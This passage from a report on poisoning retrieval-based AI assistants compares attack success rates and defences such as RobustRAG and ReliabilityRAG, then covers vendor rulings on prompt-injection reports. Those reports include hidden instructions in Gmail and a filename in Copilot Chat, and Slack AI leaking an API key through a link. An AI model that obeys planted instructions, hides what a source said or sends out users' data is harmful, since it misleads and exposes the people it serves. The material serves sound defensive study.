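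| Planted texts per question | SciFact: planted text in top ten | SciFact: relevant genuine document in top ten | NFCorpus: planted text in top ten | NFCorpus: relevant genuine document in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 66.3% | 0% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 64.7% | 88.9% | 60.7% |
| 3 | 100% | 59.3% | 90.7% | 57.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 54.7% | 91.0% | 55.1% |

A single planted text nearly always reached the top ten, and adding more mainly pushed genuine documents out. Even with five planted texts, more than half of the questions still had a relevant genuine document in the top ten, so the outcome would often depend on how the model handled the conflict between planted and genuine texts.

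These planted texts included the whole question, which favours the attacker. On long SciFact questions, when five planted texts each contained only two randomly chosen words from the question, at least one of them reached the top ten 39.5% of the time. With four words, the figure was 89.5%.

Sung and colleagues also tried a reranker designed to increase variety. It first picks the document that best matches the question, then ranks documents higher if they differ from those already picked. This did not reduce the share of questions with a planted text in the top ten, probably because a planted text built around the question is often the best match, so the reranker picks it first.

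### How much one false document changes

Several experiments with search agents varied how many false documents the agent could find. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), deep-research agents never reached the false conclusion without a misleading document. With one, they reached it in 54.7% of cases on average. The rate peaked at 61.0% with three misleading documents and was 58.3% with five.

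*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) kept the number of search results at ten. In a version of the test where agents did not interact, the models accepted the claim 88.1% of the time when one of the ten results was fabricated and at least 98.0% of the time when five or more were.

As with PoisonedRAG, though, the other nine results may not have addressed the false claim, so the high success rate with one fabricated result does not rule out the possibility that the assistant follows the majority of sources that address a claim.

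*DRNOISE* (2026) avoids much of this problem because the original records stayed available when the experimenters added a misleading document. The accuracy of four strong models still fell by 66.0 to 87.7 percentage points, with GPT-5.4 dropping from 81.7% to 15.7%. The models had found the right answer in the same records before the false document was added, so access to correct evidence did not protect them. This is the strongest result here for the view that one bad source can be enough, but it does not show how many independent sources would have changed the outcome.

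One experiment, in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), came close to testing dilution. It kept five planted texts and raised the number of retrieved passages, k, from 5 to 20, which added up to 15 other passages. The paper suggests that these passages may weaken the attack, but it reports how often a detector caught the planted text, not how often the attack succeeded at each k.

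### The experiment that would decide it

Most of these experiments varied the number of planted texts or the total number of passages, but the dispute is about the number of independent genuine sources. To settle it, researchers would need to change only that number and keep the model and the attack the same. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) distinguishes K, the number of passages the system retrieves, from B, the number of texts the attacker may plant per question, and the experiment would hold both constant.

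Suppose the false claim is that the CCR8 trial has stopped. The model always reads 17 passages, one of which is planted. Zero, one, two, four, eight or 16 of the others independently report that the trial is still recruiting. Passages of similar length about other trials fill the remaining places. This keeps the amount of text the same, so a longer input can't explain a change in the result. The researchers would also shuffle the passages, because some models give more weight to the first one.

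Counting independent sources would require a rule for independence. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) offers one that groups sources by the origin of their evidence. Two articles count as independent if they draw on separate interviews, experiments or datasets. Reprints of one press release count as a single source, as do several channels of the same organisation.

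The competing models then predict different attack success rates:

| Independent genuine sources | Majority rule | Influence shared equally | One bad source is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% (a tie) | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 8 | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 6% | 100% |

Real rates would start below 100%, because models reject some planted texts even when nothing contradicts them. The important result is how quickly the rate falls as genuine sources are added. A hundred questions per condition would be too few, since a measured rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about ten points. Reliably detecting a drop from 50% to 40% would take nearly 400 questions per condition, or fewer if the same questions were used in every condition.

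A second version would replace the independent sources with copies of one genuine article. If copies lowered the success rate as much as independent reports did, the model would be counting repetitions, and an attacker could exploit that by publishing more posts. A third version would use requests for recommendations, such as restaurants near Austin, instead of questions about a disputed fact.

All three versions measure only what the model does with the passages it receives. A wider search can also bring in more planted text, as Pereira and colleagues found, so the researchers would need to repeat the test with the search step included.

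Researchers could do this on the live web without comparing ten different products, by using OpenAI's API to restrict the search to a list of permitted sites. They could publish one harmless false claim on a permitted site, then add reliable sites that cover the same subject a few at a time. The model and the attack would stay the same. Search results could still change from day to day, so the researchers would have to run all the conditions on the same days.

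## Whether an assistant can be built to benefit from more sources

The majority model assumes that an assistant counts its sources, which ordinary assistants do not do. Several research teams have built systems that approximate this counting. In these systems, more passages can give more protection if enough of them address the question.

### Why one passage can sway the whole answer

An ordinary assistant joins its top k passages into one prompt, and the model writes its answer from all of them, so a single passage can have a disproportionate influence. A planted passage can also contain text meant to change how the model treats the others. For example, Eve's report in ConfusedPilot included a statement that it trumped all other documents, and the ToxicRAG texts described the correct answer as an outdated belief.

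If the model instead reads each passage in a separate call, the planted passage can't discredit the others. It can still cause a false answer in its own call, but it doesn't affect the answers from the other calls.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built a defence called RobustRAG on this idea, which they call isolate-then-aggregate. It works as follows:

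1. The search returns k passages, ten by default.
2. The system sends each passage to the model separately, together with the question. The model must reply "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
3. The system sets aside the "I don't know" replies.
4. It combines the remaining answers. For multiple-choice questions, the answer with the most votes wins.

### Working the guarantee

Suppose the biotech researcher asks whether the CCR8 trial is still recruiting. Seven of the ten passages support "yes", two support "no", and one supports neither answer. If an attacker replaces two of the "yes" passages with "no" passages, the count changes from 7 to 2 to 5 to 4, and the assistant still answers correctly. Replacing three makes the count 4 to 5, and the assistant wrongly answers "no".

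In general, if the leading answer has w votes and the attacker's answer has r, the leader survives k′ switched votes as long as

w − k′ > r + k′, or w − r > 2k′

A planted passage gets only one vote, however persuasive it is. With only one passage, a single planted text determines the answer. Three passages that all agree can withstand one switched vote, five can withstand two, and nine can withstand four.

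Switched votes are the worst case. An attacker who adds pages usually pushes out the passages at the bottom of the list. If those were the abstaining passage and one of the two "no" votes, two planted texts would leave the count at 7 to 3.

Passages that abstain give no protection, however. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) found that only 19–31% of the documents in Google results for three standard sets of questions contained the right answer word for word. Two or three documents out of ten might therefore vote for the right answer, and three planted texts could match them. For a made-up supplement such as Ulvexa, nine passages would abstain and the seller's page would win with one vote. A designer could require at least three agreeing passages, but the assistant would then refuse to answer some questions that have only one good source.

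### Voting on free text

Most questions don't have a fixed list of answers, and a simple vote would count "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. RobustRAG has two methods for avoiding this problem.

The first method extracts the keywords from each separate answer, counts each one once per answer and drops the rare ones. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. For short answers, a keyword must appear in at least a fifth of the answers that did not abstain, or in three of them, whichever is lower. A word that only the planted passage supplied is therefore dropped when there are nine such answers but kept when there are five or fewer, so the filter is weakest when few passages address the question.

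The second method combines the answers while the model is writing. At each step, the system adds up the probabilities that the separate calls give to each possible next word and normally picks the word with the highest total. A probability can't exceed 1, so one planted passage can add at most 1 to any word's total.

Xiang and colleagues tested both with one planted passage among ten. On 100 questions about recent news, an undefended Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave the attacker's answer 80% of the time when the planted passage contained false evidence. Keyword counting cut this to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 16% to 72%.

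Certified accuracy, the calculated share of answers that would stay correct whatever the planted passage contained, was 38% for the same model and questions. This is much lower than the measured 72% because it allows for the worst possible attack, even one nobody has invented yet. In the multiple-choice version, where a plain vote is enough, certified accuracy was 71%.

Certified accuracy and accuracy without an attack both rose as the number of retrieved passages (k) increased from 2 to 20. The gains were smaller beyond ten passages because lower-ranked ones usually add less relevant information. Reading more sources therefore helped this system, but the test kept the number of planted texts at one. When five of the ten passages were planted, certified accuracy fell to zero.

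### Adding search rank

A plain vote gives the tenth search result the same weight as the first, although an attacker usually finds it harder to reach first place. ReliabilityRAG, which Shen and colleagues built, takes rank into account. It also starts by getting a separate answer from each document. A second, smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents. The main model then reads the whole chosen set in one prompt and writes the final answer.

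In the CCR8 example, the seven "yes" documents would form the largest set. If an attacker tied the count at five to five, the set containing the top search result would win.

Checking every possible set is quick for up to about 20 documents but impractical for 50. For longer lists, the system draws 20 random samples of two documents each, gets an answer from each sample and looks for the largest consistent set among those answers. Each document is 10% less likely to be selected than the one ranked just above it, so the first of 50 documents fills about 10% of the places in the samples and the last about 0.06%.

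Shen and colleagues planted one document at different positions. It contained an instruction to give a wrong answer, repeated ten times. These are the shares of correct answers on 500 questions from Natural Questions, one of the collections used in the PoisonedRAG experiments:

| Documents | Model | Method | No attack | Planted 1st | Planted 25th | Planted last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Mistral-7B | Undefended | 56.2% | 40.0% | – | 13.6% |
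| 10 | Mistral-7B | ReliabilityRAG | 60.0% | 54.8% | – | 58.0% |
| 10 | GPT-4o-mini | Undefended | 66.6% | 31.2% | – | 41.0% |
| 10 | GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | – | 65.4% |
| 50 | Mistral-7B | Undefended | 60.8% | 40.4% | 20.6% | 11.8% |
| 50 | Mistral-7B | ReliabilityRAG | 62.8% | 51.6% | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| 50 | GPT-4o-mini | Undefended | 65.4% | 30.2% | 55.2% | 49.4% |
| 50 | GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG | 68.6% | 60.8% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

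The defence nearly cancelled the effect of a planted document at the bottom of the list. It also helped when the planted document came first, but accuracy was still about five to eleven points lower than without an attack. Going from 10 documents to 50 didn't clearly improve accuracy in that case, but the system also switched from exact search to sampling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of documents.

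Trusting the search ranking can also help an attacker whose document ranks high. In a separate test with 50 documents, the planted document got into the final set for 61% of questions when it ranked first, 12% when it ranked 25th and under 1% when it ranked last. With the planted document in first place, RobustRAG gave the attacker's answer less often than ReliabilityRAG did. An attacker would therefore benefit from posting in a thread that already ranks first.

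ReliabilityRAG's gain was also smaller against false evidence. With ten documents and a false passage in first place, it raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on Natural Questions from 58.6% to 64.2%. On the 100 news questions, it raised accuracy from 45% to 70%.

ReliabilityRAG puts the chosen documents back into one prompt, which partly undoes the protection that isolation provided. A planted document could instruct the model to give the correct answer when it reads the document alone and a false one when other documents are present. Its answer would then match those from the genuine documents during the check, but the document would mislead the model afterwards. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover this attack, and they have not tested it. RobustRAG's keyword method avoids the problem because its final prompt contains no passages.

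They did test a different trick, in which the planted document contains an instruction to answer "A or B", where A is correct. The contradiction check rarely flags this, and the document got into the final set more often. Accuracy did not fall, because the model then often chose A.

### From eight passages to sixteen

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of passages by their embeddings, without asking the model for an answer from each one. The system retrieves eight passages by default and forms every possible group of three. It selects the group with the shortest distance to more than half of the other groups. It then averages that group's embeddings, giving more weight to passages similar to the question, and the model answers from this average.

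The method depends on most groups being free of planted text. This is easier to achieve with more passages, as a count of the groups shows:

| Passages | Groups of three | Clean groups, one planted text | Most planted texts that leave a clean majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56 | 35 (63%) | 1 |
| 12 | 220 | 165 (75%) | 2 |
| 16 | 560 | 455 (81%) | 3 |

Tan and colleagues kept one planted text and raised k from 8 to 12 and 16. They report that robustness improved, measured as a calculated limit on how far planted text can move the average. Their limit for Mistral-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions often need facts from two documents, fell from an angle of about 76 degrees to 66. A smaller angle means that the average stays closer to where it would have been without the attack, but it does not guarantee a correct answer.

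The attack success rate is less clear evidence. On HotpotQA, it fell from 12% with eight passages to 2% with 16, but the main experiment had measured only 3% for what appears to be the same eight-passage setting. On the other two collections, it was already zero with eight passages. As the number of passages rose, accuracy dropped from 70% to 52% on Natural Questions but increased from 62% to 68% on MS-MARCO.

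The method also depends on groups with planted text being separate from clean groups in embedding space. The system can't reliably tell an attacker's passage from a genuine one if their embeddings are nearly the same, as they might be when the attacker copies a news item and changes one name.

### The price of protection

All three methods take extra computing time. With ten passages, RobustRAG's keyword method makes up to 11 calls to the model instead of one. Each call is short, so the two versions of RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as an undefended system in tests by Xiang and colleagues. With ten documents, ReliabilityRAG took a median of 0.61 seconds, compared with 0.17 without the defence. With 50 documents, it took 1.32 seconds, compared with 0.25. Those times are for Mistral-7B on a powerful graphics processor, and a larger model would take longer per call.

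PRA-RAG slows down faster as k grows, because the number of groups rises steeply. On Natural Questions, it took about 6 seconds with 8 passages, 18 seconds with 12 and 68 seconds with 16. Checking a random sample of 200 groups instead of all of them cut the time for 16 passages to about 11 seconds. Tan and colleagues measured about 27 seconds for RobustRAG on their own equipment, far more than Xiang and colleagues had reported, so times can be compared only within a single study.

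Some defences also make the assistant worse when nobody is attacking it. RobustRAG's keyword counting loses much of what a longer answer needs. When Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write short biographies, it scored 81 out of 100 without a defence, 61 with RobustRAG and 80 with ReliabilityRAG. In Tan and colleagues' tests, PRA-RAG lowered accuracy on Natural Questions by one point with Mistral-7B but by 14 with Vicuna-7B, another small model.

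Isolation also makes it harder to answer questions that combine facts from several documents. Suppose the researcher asks where the CCR8 trial's lead scientist studied. One page names the scientist and another lists her degrees. Neither page answers the question alone, so the model abstains on both. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer, and they suggest splitting harder ones into parts. As a compromise, they also suggest putting two or three passages in each prompt. This keeps more facts together but leaves fewer votes, since ten passages in groups of three make only four groups.

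The loss may be smaller than this example suggests. When Tan and colleagues tested HotpotQA without an attack, adding RobustRAG raised accuracy from 55% to 57% with Mistral-7B but lowered it from 55% to 44% with Vicuna-7B. Some of these questions may be answerable from a single passage or from the model's memory.

Recommendations raise another difficulty, which none of the three teams tested. Praise for one restaurant doesn't contradict praise for another, so ReliabilityRAG's contradiction check could let through praise for an invented restaurant such as Sol Azteca. Keyword counting would probably remove it when enough other pages contain answers, but it would also remove a good restaurant that only one reviewer had visited.

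### Many pages that agree

If an assistant takes a vote among its sources, an attacker can plant more of them. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) spreads one false claim over five documents so that none of them looks very suspicious. Each document has a target length of about 120 words, of which only about 19 to 29 promote the false claim. One stresses details that make the claim plausible, another links the question to ideas associated with it, and a third blurs the difference between the true and the false answer. The fourth treats the claim as background knowledge, and the last states it briefly in a neutral tone.

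In tests of 108 combinations of settings, the attack worked by accumulating weak hints. Passing more passages to the model, up to five, made several hints more likely to appear together. Clean databases and better search methods could reduce the hints' influence. None of the combinations included a voting defence.

Isolation might weaken this attack, because the model may answer "I don't know" when it reads a document alone that only hints at the false answer. But an attacker who knows about the vote can write five documents that each state the false answer clearly. If all five reach the top ten, RobustRAG's guarantee no longer holds. ReliabilityRAG has the same weakness, because five documents written to agree with each other form a consistent set. Genuine documents would outvote them only if more than five were consistent with each other, or if exactly five were and they included the top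 search result.

Such agreement is cheap to produce. The Fudan team's $14 purchase resulted in 13 posts across five platforms. A system that allowed only one vote per platform would still give those posts five votes. It would have to group them by common origin to count them as one.

Before testing ReliabilityRAG against several planted documents, Shen and colleagues replaced every document that lacked the answer with a reworded copy of one that had it. With four of ten documents planted, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of the news questions correctly and RobustRAG about 26%. These results depend on counting copies as votes. Some of the votes for the correct answer came from copies, so the test partly measures the protection that repetition provides.

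### Filtering before the vote

Xiang and colleagues recommend removing planted passages during the search, before the vote. In the CCR8 example, three planted replacements changed the vote to 4 to 5. A filter that caught two of them would restore a 4 to 3 majority for "yes". If it also discarded one genuine "yes" passage, the vote would be tied.

RAGPart and TRIS are two defences that could help an assistant benefit from more sources. RAGPart splits documents into fragments, so that planted wording in one fragment does less to get the whole document retrieved. It is aimed at text written to match a query, so it would help less against an ordinary-looking news item. TRIS includes the check against the model's own knowledge described earlier, but the model knows little about recent news. Spreading a claim thinly over several documents also makes it harder to catch with any filter that judges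 each document separately.

### Use in commercial assistants

None of the three papers on voting and grouping names a commercial assistant that uses its method, so it is unclear whether vendors have built something similar. Microsoft's published defences for Copilot target planted instructions and do not check whether documents agree. Shen and colleagues caution that their results come from standard research datasets and that a live commercial search service may bring problems they did not foresee.

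A company that builds an assistant to answer questions from its own files could add keyword voting itself, because the method needs only the model's answers and so works with any model. The method is harder to add to a product such as ChatGPT search, where the vendor decides whether the model reads the pages together or one at a time.

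## The vendors' view that the behaviour is intended

Whether a vendor owes its users defences like these depends partly on what it thinks has gone wrong. If a planted page makes ChatGPT say that a CCR8 trial has stopped, OpenAI could treat the answer as a security flaw or as a mistake that a later model may avoid. Vendors tend to treat such answers as mistakes when the only result is a false or strange answer. They give their reasons in replies to researchers and in the rules of their bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report security flaws.

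### The case in the vendors' terms

On this view, the system worked as intended. The user asked a question, the search found a document the user was allowed to read, and the assistant reported its contents. The document's author is responsible for any errors in it.

Security teams also usually reserve the word "vulnerability" for a flaw that gives someone access they shouldn't have, for example to read a stranger's mail or change files in another person's account. The seller of Ulvexa, the invented supplement, gains no such access by publishing a web page. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* requires a report to demonstrate a security impact on the service, and it typically pays nothing for prompt injections that "do not have a security impact on users other than the attacker".

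If the behaviour is intended, a wrong answer is a quality problem, which vendors handle through other channels. Google wants users to report worrying content with the in-product feedback button. According to Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier*, the button records details that its safety staff need to diagnose the problem, such as the user's context and the model version. This approach is convenient for Google, but it is also practical, because an answer that changes from run to run is hard to reproduce from a written report, and removing one planted page corrects the answer to only one question.

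The last argument is that no patch can remove the weakness, because a language model processes the user's request and the retrieved text as one stream of words. Google has a category for problems of this kind, called "abuse risk". Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish an abuse risk, which is often inherent in a useful feature, from a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that requires a fix. For an abuse risk, Google would normally keep the feature and add protections against people exploiting it at scale.

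Researchers who find these flaws often agree with vendors about the cause. Aim Security, which discovered EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, told Fortune (2025) that the problem came from a fundamental design flaw in agents built on language models, and compared it to the software weaknesses that let attackers take over computers in the 1990s. But Aim drew the opposite conclusion, that the danger extends well beyond Copilot. The lack of a complete fix explains why a vendor might not promise one, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is harmless or that partial defences are useless.

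### Gemini for Workspace

The ruling critics cite most literally is about Gemini for Workspace, the version of Google's assistant that works inside Gmail, Slides and Drive. In 2024, the AI security company HiddenLayer published three sets of attacks on it, all using hidden instructions.

For the Gmail attack, the researchers sent an e-mail with instructions in white text. When the user asked about a trip to Cancún, Gemini was supposed to warn that the user's password was compromised and give a web address, imitating Google's, for changing it. The researchers also told Gemini not to reveal the e-mail's contents. They replaced the full stops in the address with a similar Arabic character so that the e-mail would not turn it into a link. Gemini displayed the false warning.

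HiddenLayer reported this and other injections to Google, which closed the ticket as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)".

In Slides, the researchers put the instructions in the speaker notes. As soon as a user opened the presentation, Gemini summarised it without being asked. The summary was a poem built around the lyrics of a well-known 1980s song. Google replied that it already knew about the issue and regarded it as intended behaviour.

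The Drive attack is the closest of the three to an attack on a retrieval-grounded assistant. The researchers stored two documents in one account, a rant about bananas and an unrelated file named "Chopin" that contained the instructions. When they asked for a summary of the banana document, Gemini followed the instructions in "Chopin" instead. They then shared the file with a second account to try to attack it too. Gemini correctly replied that this account had no banana document, but it also suggested summarising the shared file. After the researchers gave a shared document a title about bananas, a request for a summary produced the attacker's text.

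The attacker therefore had to match the document to the user's question, just as a web page has to match an assistant's search queries. HiddenLayer reports single demonstrations without success rates, so an attack may have needed several attempts.

Google's ruling is easier to defend for the song than for the e-mail. When a user asks about Cancún and gets a false password warning, Gemini has followed an order to conceal what the e-mail visibly said instead of reporting it. The argument that the assistant merely repeats its sources fits Germain's hot-dog ranking much better, because that page contained only claims and the assistants repeated them.

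### Slack AI and a quick change of position

Slack, the workplace messaging service, gave a similar reply in August 2024 and then patched the product within days. Its assistant, Slack AI, answers questions using messages from public channels and from private channels the user belongs to.

The attack in PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* targeted an API key, a password that one program uses to access another. A developer had stored the key in a private channel. The attacker, who needed an account in the same workspace but no access to that channel, created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. When the developer asked Slack AI for the key, the search retrieved both messages. Slack AI then displayed an error message with a link that invited the developer to log in again. The link contained the key, so clicking it would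 have sent the key to the attacker's website.

The answer cited only the developer's private channel, even though the attacker's message had shaped the answer. In a second test, Slack AI displayed a phishing link and did cite the attacker's channel. Users therefore could not rely on the citations to show where an instruction came from.

PromptArmor, which sells a service that monitors the AI products companies buy, reported the attack on 14 August. Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. It said that the information in PromptArmor's first video came from a public channel and that every member of a workspace can search such channels, and it added, "This is intended behavior."

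Taken literally, Slack's statement defended the search of public channels and did not say that the assistant was intended to send private keys to strangers. The company seems to have read the report as a complaint about search permissions and missed how the retrieved message changed the assistant's answer. According to Dark Reading's *Slack Patches AI Bug That Let Attackers Steal Data From Private Channels*, Slack soon announced a patch for a scenario in which someone with an account in the workspace could phish other users for data "under very limited and specific circumstances". Slack said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

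The patch also weakens the argument that nothing can be done. Slack could stop this attack by blocking one later step, such as the display of a link that carries private text to an outside site, without needing a model that can always tell instructions from data. The same approach would not work against a false sentence about a trial, because the sentence itself is harmful and there is no later step to block.

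### GitHub Copilot Chat and files in an open project

Microsoft's October 2025 ruling concerns a different kind of assistant, GitHub Copilot Chat, which helps programmers inside the code editor Visual Studio Code. Copilot Chat adds the names of the files in the open project folder to the user's prompt without using a search to select them, and the number of sources doesn't affect what is added.

Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a file whose name was an instruction for any AI assistant to open the file and do as it said. The file contained instructions to run a program that sent another file from the computer to an outside website. The user could trigger this by typing "hello". The test sent only a harmless file with the computer's system version, but an attacker could choose something more valuable and put the malicious file in a shared code project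 for others to download.

The attack did not work every time. Some steps required the user's approval, although Tenable points out that people working with an agent may approve actions quickly without understanding them.

Microsoft replied on 3 October 2025 that the behaviour was not a security vulnerability. Tenable paraphrases Microsoft as saying that it fitted the intended design of Workspace Trust, a feature that asks users whether they trust a folder before the editor runs code from it. Tenable says there will be no fix, although Microsoft wrote on 22 October that it was sharing the data with its engineers. In its reply, Microsoft places responsibility on the user, who chose to trust the folder. A person who asks ChatGPT about a supplement makes no comparable choice about each page the search retrieves.

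### Flaws that Microsoft accepted

Microsoft has accepted other reports as security flaws and fixed the products. These flaws include EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) and CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301). The numbers come from CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws.

EchoLeak let an outsider plant instructions by e-mail and try to extract a company's data through Copilot. Microsoft told Fortune that it had updated its products before the flaw affected any customers, that customers did not need to act, and that it was adding further defences. It did not argue that Copilot was working as designed when it read the e-mail.

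Microsoft took longer to address CoSnitch, a flaw that researchers at the security company Varonis reported in December 2025. It did so in mid-August 2026 with a change on its own servers, and did not explain how the change worked. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes the flaw as another case of indirect prompt injection and says that Varonis found no evidence of abuse.

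In its advisory of 18 August 2026, Microsoft classified CoSnitch as an information disclosure and rated it Critical. The flaw scored 8.8 on the standard 10-point scale for security flaws. The attacker needed no account, but the victim had to do something, such as click a link. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and said it was publishing the advisory for transparency. Vendors can therefore fix an online assistant before anyone outside the company hears of the problem, so the absence of an advisory doesn't prove that a vendor did nothing.

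### Leaked data and false answers

These rulings suggest a simple rule that leaked data is a vulnerability and false answers are intended behaviour. The table tests this rule on nine cases, including two from the earlier discussion of Copilot: the "tampering" flaw of June 2026 and Måløy's Word document, which made Copilot halve the figures in a report.

| Case | How planted text reached the assistant | Could data leave? | Vendor's response |
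|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Gmail | E-mail from the attacker | Not shown | Google: intended |
| Gemini in Slides | Notes in the open file | Not shown | Google: intended |
| Gemini in Drive | Retrieval, including from a shared file | Not shown | Google: intended |
| Slack AI | Retrieval from a public channel | Yes | Slack: intended, then patched |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | File in the open project | Yes | Microsoft: not a vulnerability |
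| EchoLeak | Retrieval of an outsider's e-mail | Yes | Microsoft: fixed |
| CoSnitch | Indirect prompt injection | Yes | Microsoft: fixed |
| Copilot "tampering" flaw | Not disclosed | No | Microsoft: fixed |
| Måløy's Word document | Attached file, or one that Copilot found | Not shown | Microsoft: two attempted fixes |

The line predicts six of the nine outcomes, counting Slack's final position, but this result is less convincing when the vendors are considered separately. All three false answers that a vendor declined to fix come from HiddenLayer's tests of a single Google product. Among Microsoft's five cases, the line correctly predicts only EchoLeak and CoSnitch. In the other three, Microsoft rejected a demonstration in which a file left the computer and fixed two flaws that changed information without exposing any.

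Two questions together fit the cases better: whether the attack did more than change the words on the screen, for instance by sending data out or altering a document, and whether the user had agreed to trust the source. Tenable's attack did send data out, but Microsoft held that the user had agreed to trust the folder. EchoLeak sent data out through an e-mail that nobody had agreed to trust. Google apparently saw HiddenLayer's attacks as changing only what Gemini displayed.

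This rule is inferred from nine cases, and no vendor has stated it in this form. Måløy's case is borderline, since the false figures were in a draft that Copilot was writing and a user could still have checked them. The rule also explains a Microsoft position that would otherwise look inconsistent. Microsoft calls it an attack when a company uses a "Summarize with AI" button to tell an assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. It compares the practice to adware and advises users to treat links to AI assistants "with the same caution as executable downloads". No data leaves, and the eventual harm is only a biased recommendation, but the attack changes the assistant's stored memory without the user's agreement.

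Under the reconstructed rule, a web page that makes the same recommendation without changing the assistant's memory is not a vulnerability, even though readers see much the same answer and just as many may be misled.

### What the bounty and severity rules exclude

The vendors' published bounty rules are better evidence of their view than a handful of replies, but they determine only which reports earn money. A vendor may still investigate a problem that it won't pay for.

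In March 2025, Google's rules excluded using a product to generate "violative, misleading, or factually incorrect content in your own session". They covered prompt injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account or property, as well as injections into tools whose output is used for decisions that directly affect the victim.

These rules don't clearly cover planted content. The parent who reads a false answer about Ulvexa is in her own session, but the seller caused the error, and the exclusion seems to have been written for people who trick a chatbot themselves. However, nothing in her Google account has changed. Google applied the same test to manipulated training data. If an attacker influenced a model's output in a victim's session this way, a report qualified only when that output was used to change the victim's account or data.

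One example in Google's reward rules is hard to reconcile with this position. Google would reward someone who found a way to change a business's Google Maps rating with many fake reviews that its systems failed to detect, but not someone who reported a single business with suspicious ratings. By analogy, Google could reward a general method for getting invented clinics into AI answers while rejecting a report about one false answer, but the AI section of the rules contained no such provision.

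In October 2025, Google moved AI bug reports to a dedicated reward programme. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* says that the programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and alignment issues, which it also calls "content-related issues", and that Google does not consider a reward programme right for them. The exclusion probably applies only to injections that affect nothing beyond the model's output, since the earlier programme covered those that altered a victim's account.

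Microsoft has more detailed severity rules, and it recognises manipulated output as a possible security impact, separate from data theft. It defines prompt injection as inserting instructions that cause unintended output with a specific security impact. A flaw that lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions is Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and Important if the victim has to click. Microsoft rated CoSnitch Critical even though it needed some action by the victim, because Microsoft's severity table is guidance and the company also considers how easy an attack is. The table lists a further impact, that an attacker can "influence or manipulate the generated output".

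False evidence fits less well, because it contains no instructions. Microsoft treats false or misleading output created to deceive as a content issue, in a category called "information integrity". It decides whether such an issue is in scope for investigation but doesn't rate its severity. If the drug company's page told AI assistants to describe the CCR8 trial as over, someone could report that as prompt injection. If the page only stated that the trial was over, the report would more likely count as a content issue, even though the biotech researcher would read the same false sentence in both cases.

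The difference also affects how much researchers are paid. In its bounty programme for the consumer versions of Copilot, Microsoft offers up to $12,000 for information disclosure and up to $8,000 for "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection. Content issues earn nothing, though researchers can submit them as "AI derived harm" through the same website. Microsoft also typically pays nothing for types of flaw if it is already investigating broad mitigations for them, which could exclude many ordinary prompt injections.

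OpenAI has gone furthest towards paying for reports of problems that are not conventional security flaws. In March 2026, it opened a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its security programme (OpenAI, 2026). The new programme covers attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent, such as OpenAI's browser, and makes it leak sensitive information or take a harmful action. To qualify, an attack must work at least half the time. OpenAI excludes "General content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact" and gives rude language and easily found information as examples.

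Neither list includes planted answers. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they have a direct path to harm and a discrete remedy. A researcher could argue that a false medical answer meets the first condition because it harms users directly, but the second is difficult to meet when the remedy would be a better way of judging sources. The required success rate would be another obstacle if OpenAI applied it to answers. The main WARP attack, which used one altered page per topic, would not have met it.

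Anthropic has the broadest exclusion. Under its May 2026 bounty policy, it pays for reports of flaws in its infrastructure and code but excludes "Issues related to model content and responses", including hallucinations. This wording also covers planted claims, though they are not hallucinations in the usual sense because the model takes them from a source. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* likewise excludes "content issues with model prompts and responses".

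Anthropic asks people to e-mail it about safety problems. It also runs a separate reward scheme, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, but that covers universal jailbreaks (general techniques for getting past its safeguards), and a page praising a non-existent restaurant is not one.

Anthropic also shares Microsoft's view that users are responsible for the choices they make. Its programming assistant, Claude Code, has a mode that accepts all edits automatically. If other software on the computer then runs the edited files, Anthropic considers the user who turned the mode on responsible.

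Across the four companies, a report of an attack that steals data or makes an agent act against its user is much more clearly eligible for a reward than a report of one that only plants false information. Microsoft's treatment of manipulated output is the main exception. None of the rules depends on how many sources the assistant read.

### What Google and OpenAI do about manipulated answers

A vendor that calls a false answer a quality problem still has the job of improving quality. Google and OpenAI described what they do to improve it in a Wall Street Journal column that Mint republished in January 2026.

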